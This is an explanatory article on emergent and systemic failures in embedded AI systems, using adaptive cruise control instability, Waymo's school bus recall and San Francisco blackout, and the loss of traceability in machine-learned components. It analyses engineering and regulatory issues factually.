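# Emergent behaviour in embedded AI systems and why regulators find it hard to anticipate

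## What does it mean to say that an embedded AI system has emergent behaviour?

An embedded AI system is a product or machine in which an AI component perceives, decides or acts as part of a larger whole. In a driverless car, for example, learned software identifies pedestrians and vehicles in the sensor data, and other software plans a path and controls the steering and brakes. A diagnostic device that marks possible tumours on a scan is also an embedded AI system, although it moves nothing and affects the patient through the doctor who reads the result. Another example is a factory controller that uses a camera and a trained model to set the speed of a robot arm when people come near. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety and regulation of automated driving, call these "cognitive cyber-physical systems" and also include trains, delivery drones and traffic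 management.

Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can kill or injure people. Engineers need them to be more reliable than other software, such as a film recommender, which can be wrong one time in ten and still please its users. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe assurance as justifying a belief that a system will do harm only very rarely. That could mean once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to work), or typically less than once in a billion for computers that control physical machinery.

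The traditional way to reach such figures is to make the parts reliable and trace what happens when one of them breaks. That method misses emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that comes from interactions and that nobody predicted from knowledge of the parts. Burton and McDermid define a complex system as one whose behaviours are "emergent properties of the interactions between the parts of the system" and would not be predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. The word "alone" allows for the influence of the surroundings, such as weather and other road users. Because the definition says "would not" rather than "could not", it also covers behaviour that a better analysis might have predicted.

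When interactions of this kind do harm, the result is a systemic failure. Burton and McDermid define this as a system-level failure that arises from interactions between the behaviours of the system's components, or from the system's interactions with and dependence on its environment. Their definition covers people and institutions as well as machinery. For example, a driver and an automated driving system may act on inconsistent understandings of the road, or a regulator may allow a product onto the market while understanding it poorly. Bloomfield and Rushby make nearly the same distinction between "system failures" and "component failures". They class the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic system pushed the nose down, as system failures. They also caution that current AI components are unreliable enough to cause plenty of component failures.

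### A traffic jam without an accident

Traffic jams are an everyday example of emergent behaviour. In an experiment published in 2008, researchers in Japan put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Each driver was only trying to keep a sensible distance, the track had no bottleneck, and nobody crashed. But tiny differences in speed grew until some cars stood still and a jam travelled backwards round the track.

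Automation does not remove the effect. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models of the 2018 model year whose cruise control adjusts speed to the car in front. They drove more than 1,200 miles and fitted the results to a simple equation for a car's acceleration:

acceleration = k₁(s − η − t·v) + k₂(u − v)

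Here s is the gap to the car ahead, u is that car's speed and v is the following car's own speed. The constant η is the gap at a standstill, and t is the target time gap. The first term moves the car towards its target distance, the second moves its speed towards that of the car ahead, and k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each. The full model adds a short delay before the readings of s and u take effect.

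A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance at the front shrinks on its way to the back. The fitted equation was string unstable for all seven car models. Gunter and colleagues then drove seven identical cars behind a leader, and a slowdown of 6 mph at the front grew to 25 mph at the tail, where the last car's cruise control disengaged. If the growth was even, each car added about 23% to the disturbance of the car ahead, an increase that is easy to overlook in a short drive behind a single vehicle. The equation contains no machine learning, and no car had a defect in the usual sense.

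### Behaviour that has to be run to be known

Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) considers a system of small parts, a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next, and the outside conditions acting on them. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the conditions, but "only by simulation", that is, by stepping through the system's history. Bedau contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole has a causal power that does not come from its parts. He finds strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic" and of no evident use to science, and the safety of machines does not depend on it.

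Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a live cell dies if it had fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. These rules fully determine what happens, yet nobody can tell from them alone how the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, will spread and throw off debris. To learn whether it would grow for ever, people had to run it, and they found that the growth stops after 1,103 steps. Simulating further ahead also takes more effort, which is a problem for anyone who must vouch for a product over years of use.

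The line of cars is a doubtful case of emergence under this strict test, because Gunter and colleagues could judge its stability by analysing the equation, without simulating a whole line of traffic. A real motorway, with mixed makes of car, human drivers and rain, cannot be analysed this way. Burton and McDermid's definition is looser and fits engineering better, since it covers both cases.

Safety, like a traffic jam, is a property of the whole system rather than of any single part. In *Safety-III*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson illustrates this with a gun. A reliable gun can be fired safely in an empty desert if it is pointed away from the shooter, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable. An inspector who examined only the gun could not tell the two situations apart. Likewise, a pedestrian detector with a given error rate may be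 good enough for a slow campus shuttle but far too poor for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

### Faults, bugs, chance and "emergent abilities"

Bloomfield and Rushby set out the settled vocabulary that dependability engineers use for ordinary failure. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system, and the error leads to a failure, which is a departure from what people specified or expected. A cracked sensor is a fault in a component. A minus sign typed in place of a plus is a fault in the code, and a colleague can find it by comparing the code with the requirement. Emergent misbehaviour can occur even after a system has passed every such check, as with the robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. The categories overlap, however, because a small fault may set off an interaction that nobody foresaw.

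Emergence is also distinct from randomness. Burton and McDermid distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the inherent randomness of the physical world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from inadequate models of it. More data can establish how often a random event occurs, but counting events will not reveal an interaction that is missing from the model. Behaviour can also be unpredictable without any randomness, as in the Game of Life.

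Researchers who study large language models use "emergent abilities" in a different sense, for skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They dispute whether these skills really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how benchmarks score answers. That dispute is about what happens when developers make one component larger, while the concern with cars and medical devices is what a component does inside a product in use. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, argues that a trained network's ability to predict is weakly emergent because no single artificial neuron has it, yet the network's numbers and the rules for combining them determine it completely. Learned behaviour can therefore surprise a network's makers without being mysterious. Kim also warns that talk of emergence easily leads to talk of a machine with a mind of its own, and that lawyers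 would do better to trace the human causes, however dispersed they are.

### Is "emergent" only a word for ignorance?

Some engineers distrust the term for a related reason. John Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI, suspects that it is "more glitter than substance". Rushby argues that whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on the theory available. Traffic jams look emergent until the model includes the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake. Better models predict even the jams that seem to have no cause, so jams become an ordinary consequence of how cars move. On this view, weak emergence only reflects the weakness of current theories. A blunter version on the personal website Erasmatazz is that a car that steers left when its driver turns right is buggy and needs repair. The term also raises a moral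 concern, because a manufacturer that calls a crash emergent may be implying that nobody could have prevented it.

Bedau answers the charge of ignorance by arguing that the need to simulate is a formal fact about which derivations exist. He says that even an imaginary being with unlimited knowledge, who could calculate much faster than any person, would still have to run the simulation. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson and others object that a definition based on what one cannot derive can only be about knowledge.

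Regulators can accept Rushby's view that all emergent failures come from ignorance without settling the dispute over it, because the ignorance takes specific forms. Rushby argues that if engineers verify that components A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q, they cannot conclude that A, B and C together still have P. C can disturb how A and B work together while meeting every requirement set for it. Rushby gives this as the reason why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. Engineers can also miss a property that nobody thought to require. The concept of a collision applies to cars on a road but has no meaning for a brake or a steering motor, so engineers who check the brake's requirements line by line will not find it there. Rushby's slides concede that in complicated settings it may still be useful to treat emergent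 failures as different in kind.

The word "emergent" is much less useful as an excuse for accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unfamiliar ways and affect one another quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call that conclusion too pessimistic. They concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario, but argue that analysing hazards can prevent whole classes of accident, and that some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, don't require anyone to predict the cause. Safety specialists still disagree about how far design can go in preventing accidents. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), Leveson regards reliance on human improvisation as a sign that designers have left hazards uncontrolled, while many in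 resilience engineering hold that every design is incomplete and that operators will always have to fill the gaps.

Calling behaviour "emergent", then, is best understood as saying that particular people did not foresee it from their analyses of the system's parts. It also implies that they missed something about how the parts interact, so a new part may not fix the problem. The term does not settle whether the makers should have foreseen the behaviour.

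### The terms that engineers and regulators use

For a product under review, much of that knowledge is in the specification, the written statement of what the system must do and under what conditions. People always intend more than it states. They may intend a system to "take care near children", for example, but the specification has to turn that into distances, speeds and some test of what counts as a child. Burton and McDermid call the difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap. They trace it to unpredictable surroundings, to the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and to the transfer of decisions from a person to a device that lacks the person's grasp of context. A human driver fills in what the rules leave out, so as more of the driving is automated, more of what the driver supplied has to be written down.

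Burton and McDermid sort the resulting uncertainty by where it lies:

- Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether anyone has fully defined safe behaviour, or described the conditions of use well enough to judge whether the test data cover them.
- Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform, for instance when a sensor meets heavy rain or a learned model meets something new.
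- Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the argument for safety itself: whether the evidence is sound, and whether it will stay valid as the product and its surroundings change.

They also grade uncertainty by how much people can say about it. People can describe some uncertainty with a probability distribution, and some only with plausible scenarios. The worst kind, ontological uncertainty, covers what nobody knows they are missing, and exposing it requires evidence from outside the system.

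A triggering condition is a situation that exposes a weakness in a system whose parts all work as built, such as light that a camera cannot handle. The term comes from ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles that covers hazards caused by the limits of a design, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Developers following ISO 21448 search for triggering conditions and then argue that those they haven't found are unlikely enough to be acceptable. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard offers no guidance on how to set a numerical limit, and that some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems. Once developers know of a condition, they can redesign the system or narrow its operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend it to operate.

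A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An acceptably safe system can still carry residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. For automated driving, the European Union has mentioned a target of one hazardous event in ten million hours.

Authorities can examine a product before or after it enters use. Pre-market approval is any official or third-party check that the product must pass before sale or use. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator can act afterwards. Post-market surveillance means collecting and reviewing evidence about products already in use. Leveson says its purpose is to find out whether the assumptions behind the design and its certification still hold. Burton and McDermid summarise a proposal from Britain's Centre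 for Data Ethics and Innovation that combines approval with later oversight. A manufacturer of automated vehicles would submit a safety case before deployment, and an in-use regulator would then compare the accident rate on the road with a target. If one manufacturer's vehicles exceeded the target, the regulator might work with that firm on its evidence and design. If every make did equally badly, the regulator might conclude that the specification was at fault and revise the rules.

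## How can a system behave dangerously when nothing in it is broken?

In the autumn of 2025, driverless cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars belonged to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. That December, during a power cut in San Francisco, many of Waymo's cars stood still in the streets and blocked traffic. Waymo traced neither problem to a broken part. It attributed the school bus failures to a software update that changed how an older feature behaved. In the power cut, a cautious rule that suited a single car failed when hundreds of cars followed it at once. Both cases led to company filings and official inquiries detailed enough to show what happened step by step.

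### Waymo and the school buses

School buses in the United States have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while these are in use. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, for a recall that covered 3,067 vehicles. The form has a field for the part number of the recalled equipment. Waymo entered "N/A" because the recalled item was a series of software releases that began on 20 August 2025 and ended before 5 November.

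The explanation involves three functions of the software:

- The car stops for a school bus that has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
- The car avoids holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If it is in the way of one, it moves.
- The software predicts what other road users intend to do.

Waymo's cars had avoided holding up priority vehicles for some time without this problem. The 20 August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software made predictions. It then sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to that bus or to another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

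Waymo did not describe the new predictions, but they could have this effect if, for example, the software predicts that a bus picking up children will pull out within a few seconds. A car waiting near the front of the bus would then be in its predicted path. Clearing the road for a departing bus is polite, but it is dangerous if the bus stays where it is and a child is about to walk round it.

Whether anything was "broken" depends partly on how good those predictions were. If the software predicted that a parked bus was about to leave, one component had made an error, and this is a less clear example of a system failing with nothing broken. But even a correct prediction should not have sent a car past a stop arm. Waymo addressed this in an update, and the software no longer ranks clearing the way for another vehicle above "appropriately remaining stationary" for a school bus. The earlier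 behaviour is an instance of the semantic gap, because people at Waymo had presumably always intended the stop arm to take priority, but the software did not reliably give it priority until the update.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company's own monitoring detected this, and the police issued no citation. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove round the front of the bus and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes this manoeuvre, which does not match the 5 mph event and may be a separate one. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October based on a single media report of the manoeuvre. Its investigators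 noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably already happened.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knows of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

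By then the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, had a software fix, and planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools. It filed the recall report on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the new software.

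The behaviour was rare enough to be hard to notice. In January 2026 Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week (Carrier Management, 2026). If "thousands" means 2,000, the seven weeks between the first and last citation contained about 14,000 encounters, or roughly one citation for every 1,200. A test team whose cars had encountered 500 school buses before the release would have had about a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Not every offence leads to a citation, but even if there were twice as many offences as citations, the team would have had about a 42% chance of missing the problem.

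### Feature interaction

Software engineers call this kind of problem a feature interaction. Two or more features each meet their own requirements, but together they produce behaviour that nobody asked for. Telephone engineers encountered it decades ago. When a customer with both call waiting and call forwarding received a second call while on the line, the two features were set up to handle it differently. Neither feature had a defect, and engineers resolved the conflict by deciding which should take precedence.

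A reviewer can compare two features directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. A product with *n* features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three, so 40 features make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A reviewer who spent one hour on each would need about five months of full-time work for the pairs and more than five further years for the groups of three. Each combination can also behave differently on a narrow street, at a junction, in the dark or beside an ambulance.

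Updates add to this work. If engineers change one of the 40 features, they have to recheck its 39 pairs with the other features and the 741 triples that include it. At an hour each, that is about five months of work, and a company like Waymo releases software far more often than that.

Three-way interactions matter here because the school bus problem seems to have needed the rule about stopping, the rule about priority vehicles and the new prediction method. The two rules had operated in the same cars before August, and Waymo saw no such behaviour until the new prediction method was added. This is the situation Rushby describes, in which evidence that components A and B work safely together stops being valid once component C changes.

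These figures overstate the problem in one respect, since most features have little to do with each other. The software that sets the cabin temperature, for example, will not make a car drive past a school bus. Engineers can concentrate on features that control the same thing, such as the brakes, or that rely on the same information. But prediction is close to the worst case, because nearly everything a driverless car does in traffic depends on its software's predictions of what others will do. A change to the predictor can therefore change how other features behave, even if engineers have not modified them.

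Reviewers can also start from the danger instead of the features. Somebody at Waymo could have asked what might make a car move again while a stop arm was still out. To answer that, they would have had to search one list of 40 features for those that can set a stationary car in motion, and the rule about priority vehicles would have been on it. The large number of combinations makes checking them one by one a poor way to look for the problem, but it does not mean that Waymo could not have foreseen it.

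Ranking rules can cause new problems. For example, a car may be waiting for a school bus when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. If the car never moves while a stop arm is out, it may hold up the ambulance. If it is allowed to move for an ambulance, the engineers have to decide how far, how slowly, and how sure the software must be that no child is near. Waymo's word "appropriately" is broad enough to cover such cases, but someone still has to work out what it means in each one.

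### What happened after the fix

The incidents continued. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three after 17 November, by which time Waymo had finished installing the update. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the district also complained of five incidents during November after an earlier update. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the correction. By January 2026 the district had counted about two dozen incidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. The NTSB is a federal body that looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall.

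NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one incident. Just before eight in the morning on 12 January, a school bus stopped and put out its stop arms on East Oltorf Street in Austin, which has two through-lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

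At this point the Waymo car's software sent the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle but does not drive it. Another car went past before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

The car had behaved correctly until a human check that is supposed to make the system safer led it to commit an offence. The assistant's wrong answer was an ordinary human error, and in that sense a component did fail. But the design of the exchange allowed one mistaken word to set the car moving. The car was already stationary, and waiting longer would have done little harm. It is unclear from the NTSB's account what the assistant could see on the screen, how long they had to reply, or whether the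 software weighed the answer against what its own sensors detected.

It is also unclear why the software sent the query. According to the Star's report, which comes from Reuters, the passing cars prompted it. The NTSB gives the order of events without saying that one caused the other. If the report is right, the human drivers who broke the law may also have influenced the car, since its software could have processed everyone else ignoring the stop signal as evidence against the signal. Engineers would then have to predict the behaviour of a system that includes both lawful and unlawful traffic.

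Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were not Waymo's, which gives some support to the company's defence. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. The company also claims a much better overall crash record than human drivers. But a low average crash rate does not make a repeated error acceptable, particularly one that affects children. A mistake in a software release is present in every car that runs it, so it can endanger people on many more streets than one careless driver can. This also makes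 the mistake easier to correct, provided that engineers have found the right cause.

The 12 January incident suggests that there may have been more than one cause. In the cases behind the recall, the software moved the car because it classed the car as an obstacle. On East Oltorf Street, it moved the car after a person said that the bus had no active signals. Correcting the ranking of rules would not have prevented that. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, takes the continuing offences as evidence that the recall did not fully address the issue. He expected the NTSB to need 12 to 24 months for its final report. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the board has added another Austin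 incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, a procedure for examining whether a recall has solved the problem. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles with the same fifth-generation driving system. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and the agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In one case that the Austin district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

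Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. The months after 17 November include the rest of that school year and the start of the next, and by then officials and bus cameras were watching Waymo's cars closely. If the later period was three times as long, equal numbers of incidents before and after would mean that the rate had fallen by two-thirds. Nobody outside the agency and the company can calculate the actual change, because NHTSA keeps the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The count does show that the fix did not end the offences, but the query still has to determine whether it corrected the fault it was meant for.

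Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging if it holds, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Waymo has meanwhile recalled its software for other reasons. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a recall over flooded roads, and NHTSA lists another over closed construction zones on freeways.

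### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the affected districts. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In doubtful cases they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they stay where they are until they get an answer.

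Each part of this rule makes sense for a single car. A dark signal may be hard to tell from one washed out by the sun or hidden by a lorry, and driving through a red light can kill someone. A short wait for confirmation is a minor inconvenience by comparison. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's public account of the day, explains that Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and that they worked well in smaller outages. Even on 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

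Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and the assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stood at crossings and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

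During those eleven hours, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the area that lasted two minutes or more. Some reports described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which cannot be right if only 829 were there. The figure also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind stationary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

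An invented example shows how such a backlog can appear after hours of calm. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and their remote assistants can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends a request about once every three hours and twenty minutes, or 300 an hour across the fleet, so the assistants are busy half the time and nobody waits long. Then the power goes out, and each car starts sending one request an hour. That is still a modest number for a single car, but the total is now 1,000 an hour, so the backlog grows by 400 requests every hour.

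| Time since demand rose | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 400 | 40 minutes |

The wait in the last column is the number of queued requests divided by the rate at which the assistants answer them. After half an hour, 200 requests are waiting and the assistants answer 600 an hour, so a car joining the queue then would stand at a crossing for 20 minutes.

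There is almost no sign of danger below 600 requests an hour. Demand could nearly double, from 300 to 590, and the assistants would still keep up on average. A smaller outage that raised demand to that level would have seemed to prove that the arrangement worked. Recovery is also slow. If demand returns to 300 after an hour of overload, the assistants can clear the backlog of 400 at only 300 an hour, which takes another 80 minutes.

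The sum leaves out two opposing effects. A car waiting for an answer sends no further requests about new crossings, which slows the growth of the queue. But it may also block the cars behind it, some of which will then need help too. Photographs from San Francisco showed this second effect, with robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis.

Waymo's cars blocked streets that the emergency services needed. City officials described at least three such cases at a hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, and KTVU's *Waymo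 faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times. The queue for advice had therefore produced a second queue, of people trying to get the cars moved. A state law now requires companies to connect such calls to a person within 30 seconds.

### One car and a thousand cars

Waymo's account of the blackout describes a surge in requests to the cars' assistants and slow answers. In the first days afterwards, outside experts suspected a more familiar failure, a broken part. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported a theory that mobile phone service had gone down and cut the cars off from their assistants. More robust communications would have been the natural repair for that failure, but they would not shorten a queue caused by too few people answering.

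Koopman reached a similar conclusion early on, telling Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the software in the cars, because the company could not deal with so many robotaxis that needed help at once. On this view, Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have difficulties. The timeline in Waymo's filing gives this view some support, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. In the invented example, an hour is enough for a wait of seconds to grow to 40 minutes. Even a suspension does not clear the streets at once, because cars still have to reach a parking place or a depot, and that evening the route could take them through more dark crossings.

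Koopman's description attributes the fault to staffing and decisions, which a vehicle inspector would not examine. An inspector could have watched one Waymo car stop at a dark traffic signal, request help, receive an answer within seconds and cross safely, and found nothing wrong. Whether this behaviour is safe depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time and how many people are available to answer. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That may be ample on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times and for different reasons, but in a blackout hundreds of cars have the same problem within the same hour.

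In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discusses robotaxis that blocked one another. Certain cars may have to be freed before others, just as the outer cars in a full car park have to move first. Smith suggests that this is difficult for a company that treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend their time advising a car that cannot move while the car blocking it waits further down the list. Smith had seen such queues handled poorly elsewhere in the industry and warned that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would explain. His remarks were partly speculation, written before Waymo explained the jams, but they fit the company's later account of a backlog.

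Smith also questions what counts as a minimal risk condition, the engineering term for the safe state a vehicle should reach when it cannot go on. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without human help. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system still relies on a person to step in. The distinction matters more for hundreds of cars on a city's main roads during a power cut than for one car on a quiet street, because stopping in the lane then creates a hazard.

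The general danger was already known, although Waymo had not prepared for it on this scale. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had earlier called for emergency planning that took account of overwhelmed remote assistants and of driverless cars obstructing roads. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", since California loses power all the time. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company has handled a blackout badly, regulators should demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake.

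Waymo disagrees that new rules are needed. In its filing, it argued that its cars had recognised and handled dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. The first claim is fair but doesn't address Koopman and Smith's point, because a fleet can handle nearly every crossing correctly and still block an ambulance with the few cars that are waiting.

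Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner during a power cut. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars treat dark signals there as likely and send fewer requests. In the invented example, halving the requests from 1,000 to 500 an hour would bring demand below capacity and prevent the queue from forming. However, the cars then cross more junctions without input from an assistant. Whether that makes them more dangerous depends on how often the assistants used to catch mistakes and how often they introduced their own, such as the wrong answer in Austin.

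## How does machine learning produce behaviour that nobody specified?

Waymo's engineers could fix the school bus behaviour by changing the rank of a rule, because someone had written that rule. With machine learning, engineers write down much less. They supply examples of correct output, or a formula that scores results, and a training program adjusts the software until its output matches the examples or scores highly. The finished product does many things that nobody chose, and some of them appear only after it has passed its tests.

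### From written requirements to examples

In conventional development, engineers start with a requirement for the whole product, such as "the car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path", and break it down into requirements for each part. The braking software, for instance, has to calculate a stopping distance from the car's speed and the state of the road. A programmer writes the calculation and a tester checks it. If a car brakes too late, a reviewer can trace the behaviour to the line of code, and from there to the requirement and the person who approved it.

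Finding the pedestrian in a camera image is a different sort of task, because nobody can write down what every possible pedestrian looks like. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that if people could state the right output for every input, they could probably do the job without AI. Engineers therefore write only a general requirement, such as "identify humans in an image", and leave the rest to training:

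1. People collect images and mark the pedestrians in each one.
2. A program feeds the images to a model whose output depends on its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers.
3. The program compares the output with the marks and calculates an average error, L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ). Here xᵢ is one of the n images, yᵢ is its marks, w stands for all the parameters, f is the model's output, and ℓ measures how wrong that output is.
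4. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces L, and repeats this many times.
5. Engineers test the model on images that they kept out of the training, and accept it if it makes few enough errors.

Nobody in this process decides what the model should do about a person in a wheelchair or a person half hidden by an umbrella. The people marking the images come closest, for example when they choose whether to mark a man on a poster. Adelard concludes that the training data become the specification and are likely to differ from what the designers wanted. This is another case of the semantic gap, but here the most important part of the specification is a large collection of pictures, which a reviewer cannot read as a list of requirements.

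With machine learning, reviewers lose traceability, the ability to follow a behaviour back to a design decision. Britain's nuclear regulator expects two kinds of support for a computer-based safety system: evidence that its makers worked to a high standard at every stage, and an independent assessment of the result. Learned components weaken both. Good practice normally lets developers catch the mistakes of one stage in the next, but a trained model has no detailed design to inspect. Independent assessors mostly have to treat it as a black box, giving it inputs and looking at the outputs.

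Repairs are harder for the same reason. A programmer who finds a wrong stopping distance can change one line and recheck the functions that use it, but no single line makes a detector miss people with umbrellas. Engineers can add pictures of umbrellas and retrain the model, but this also shifts parameters that affect its response to every other image. Adelard warns that such changes are likely to introduce new errors and that even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result. It also doubts that "fault" is the right word, since engineers can rarely trace a mistake to a particular part of a model.

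Testing conventional software depends on knowing how it behaves between the test cases. If the code brakes for any obstacle within 30 metres, tests at 29 and 31 metres are good evidence about the other distances. Adelard says the output of an AI model is often "a poorly behaved function of the ...", with unexpected defects between the tested points. A detector might recognise a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 30 metres but miss the same person at 25, perhaps because of a shadow on their coat. Testers normally concentrate on edge cases, but these models can also fail far from any edge a tester would think of.

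Some unexpected behaviour occurs when a model fails on inputs that were rare in training. A faulty sensor, for example, can produce such inputs and cause the model that uses its data to fail too. In other cases, the model meets a loosely worded requirement in a way that nobody wanted. Adelard adds that a model's correct behaviour may also look wrong. For example, a robot may begin a sound plan with a move so unusual that its operator mistakes it for a malfunction and intervenes.

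### The same score and different behaviour

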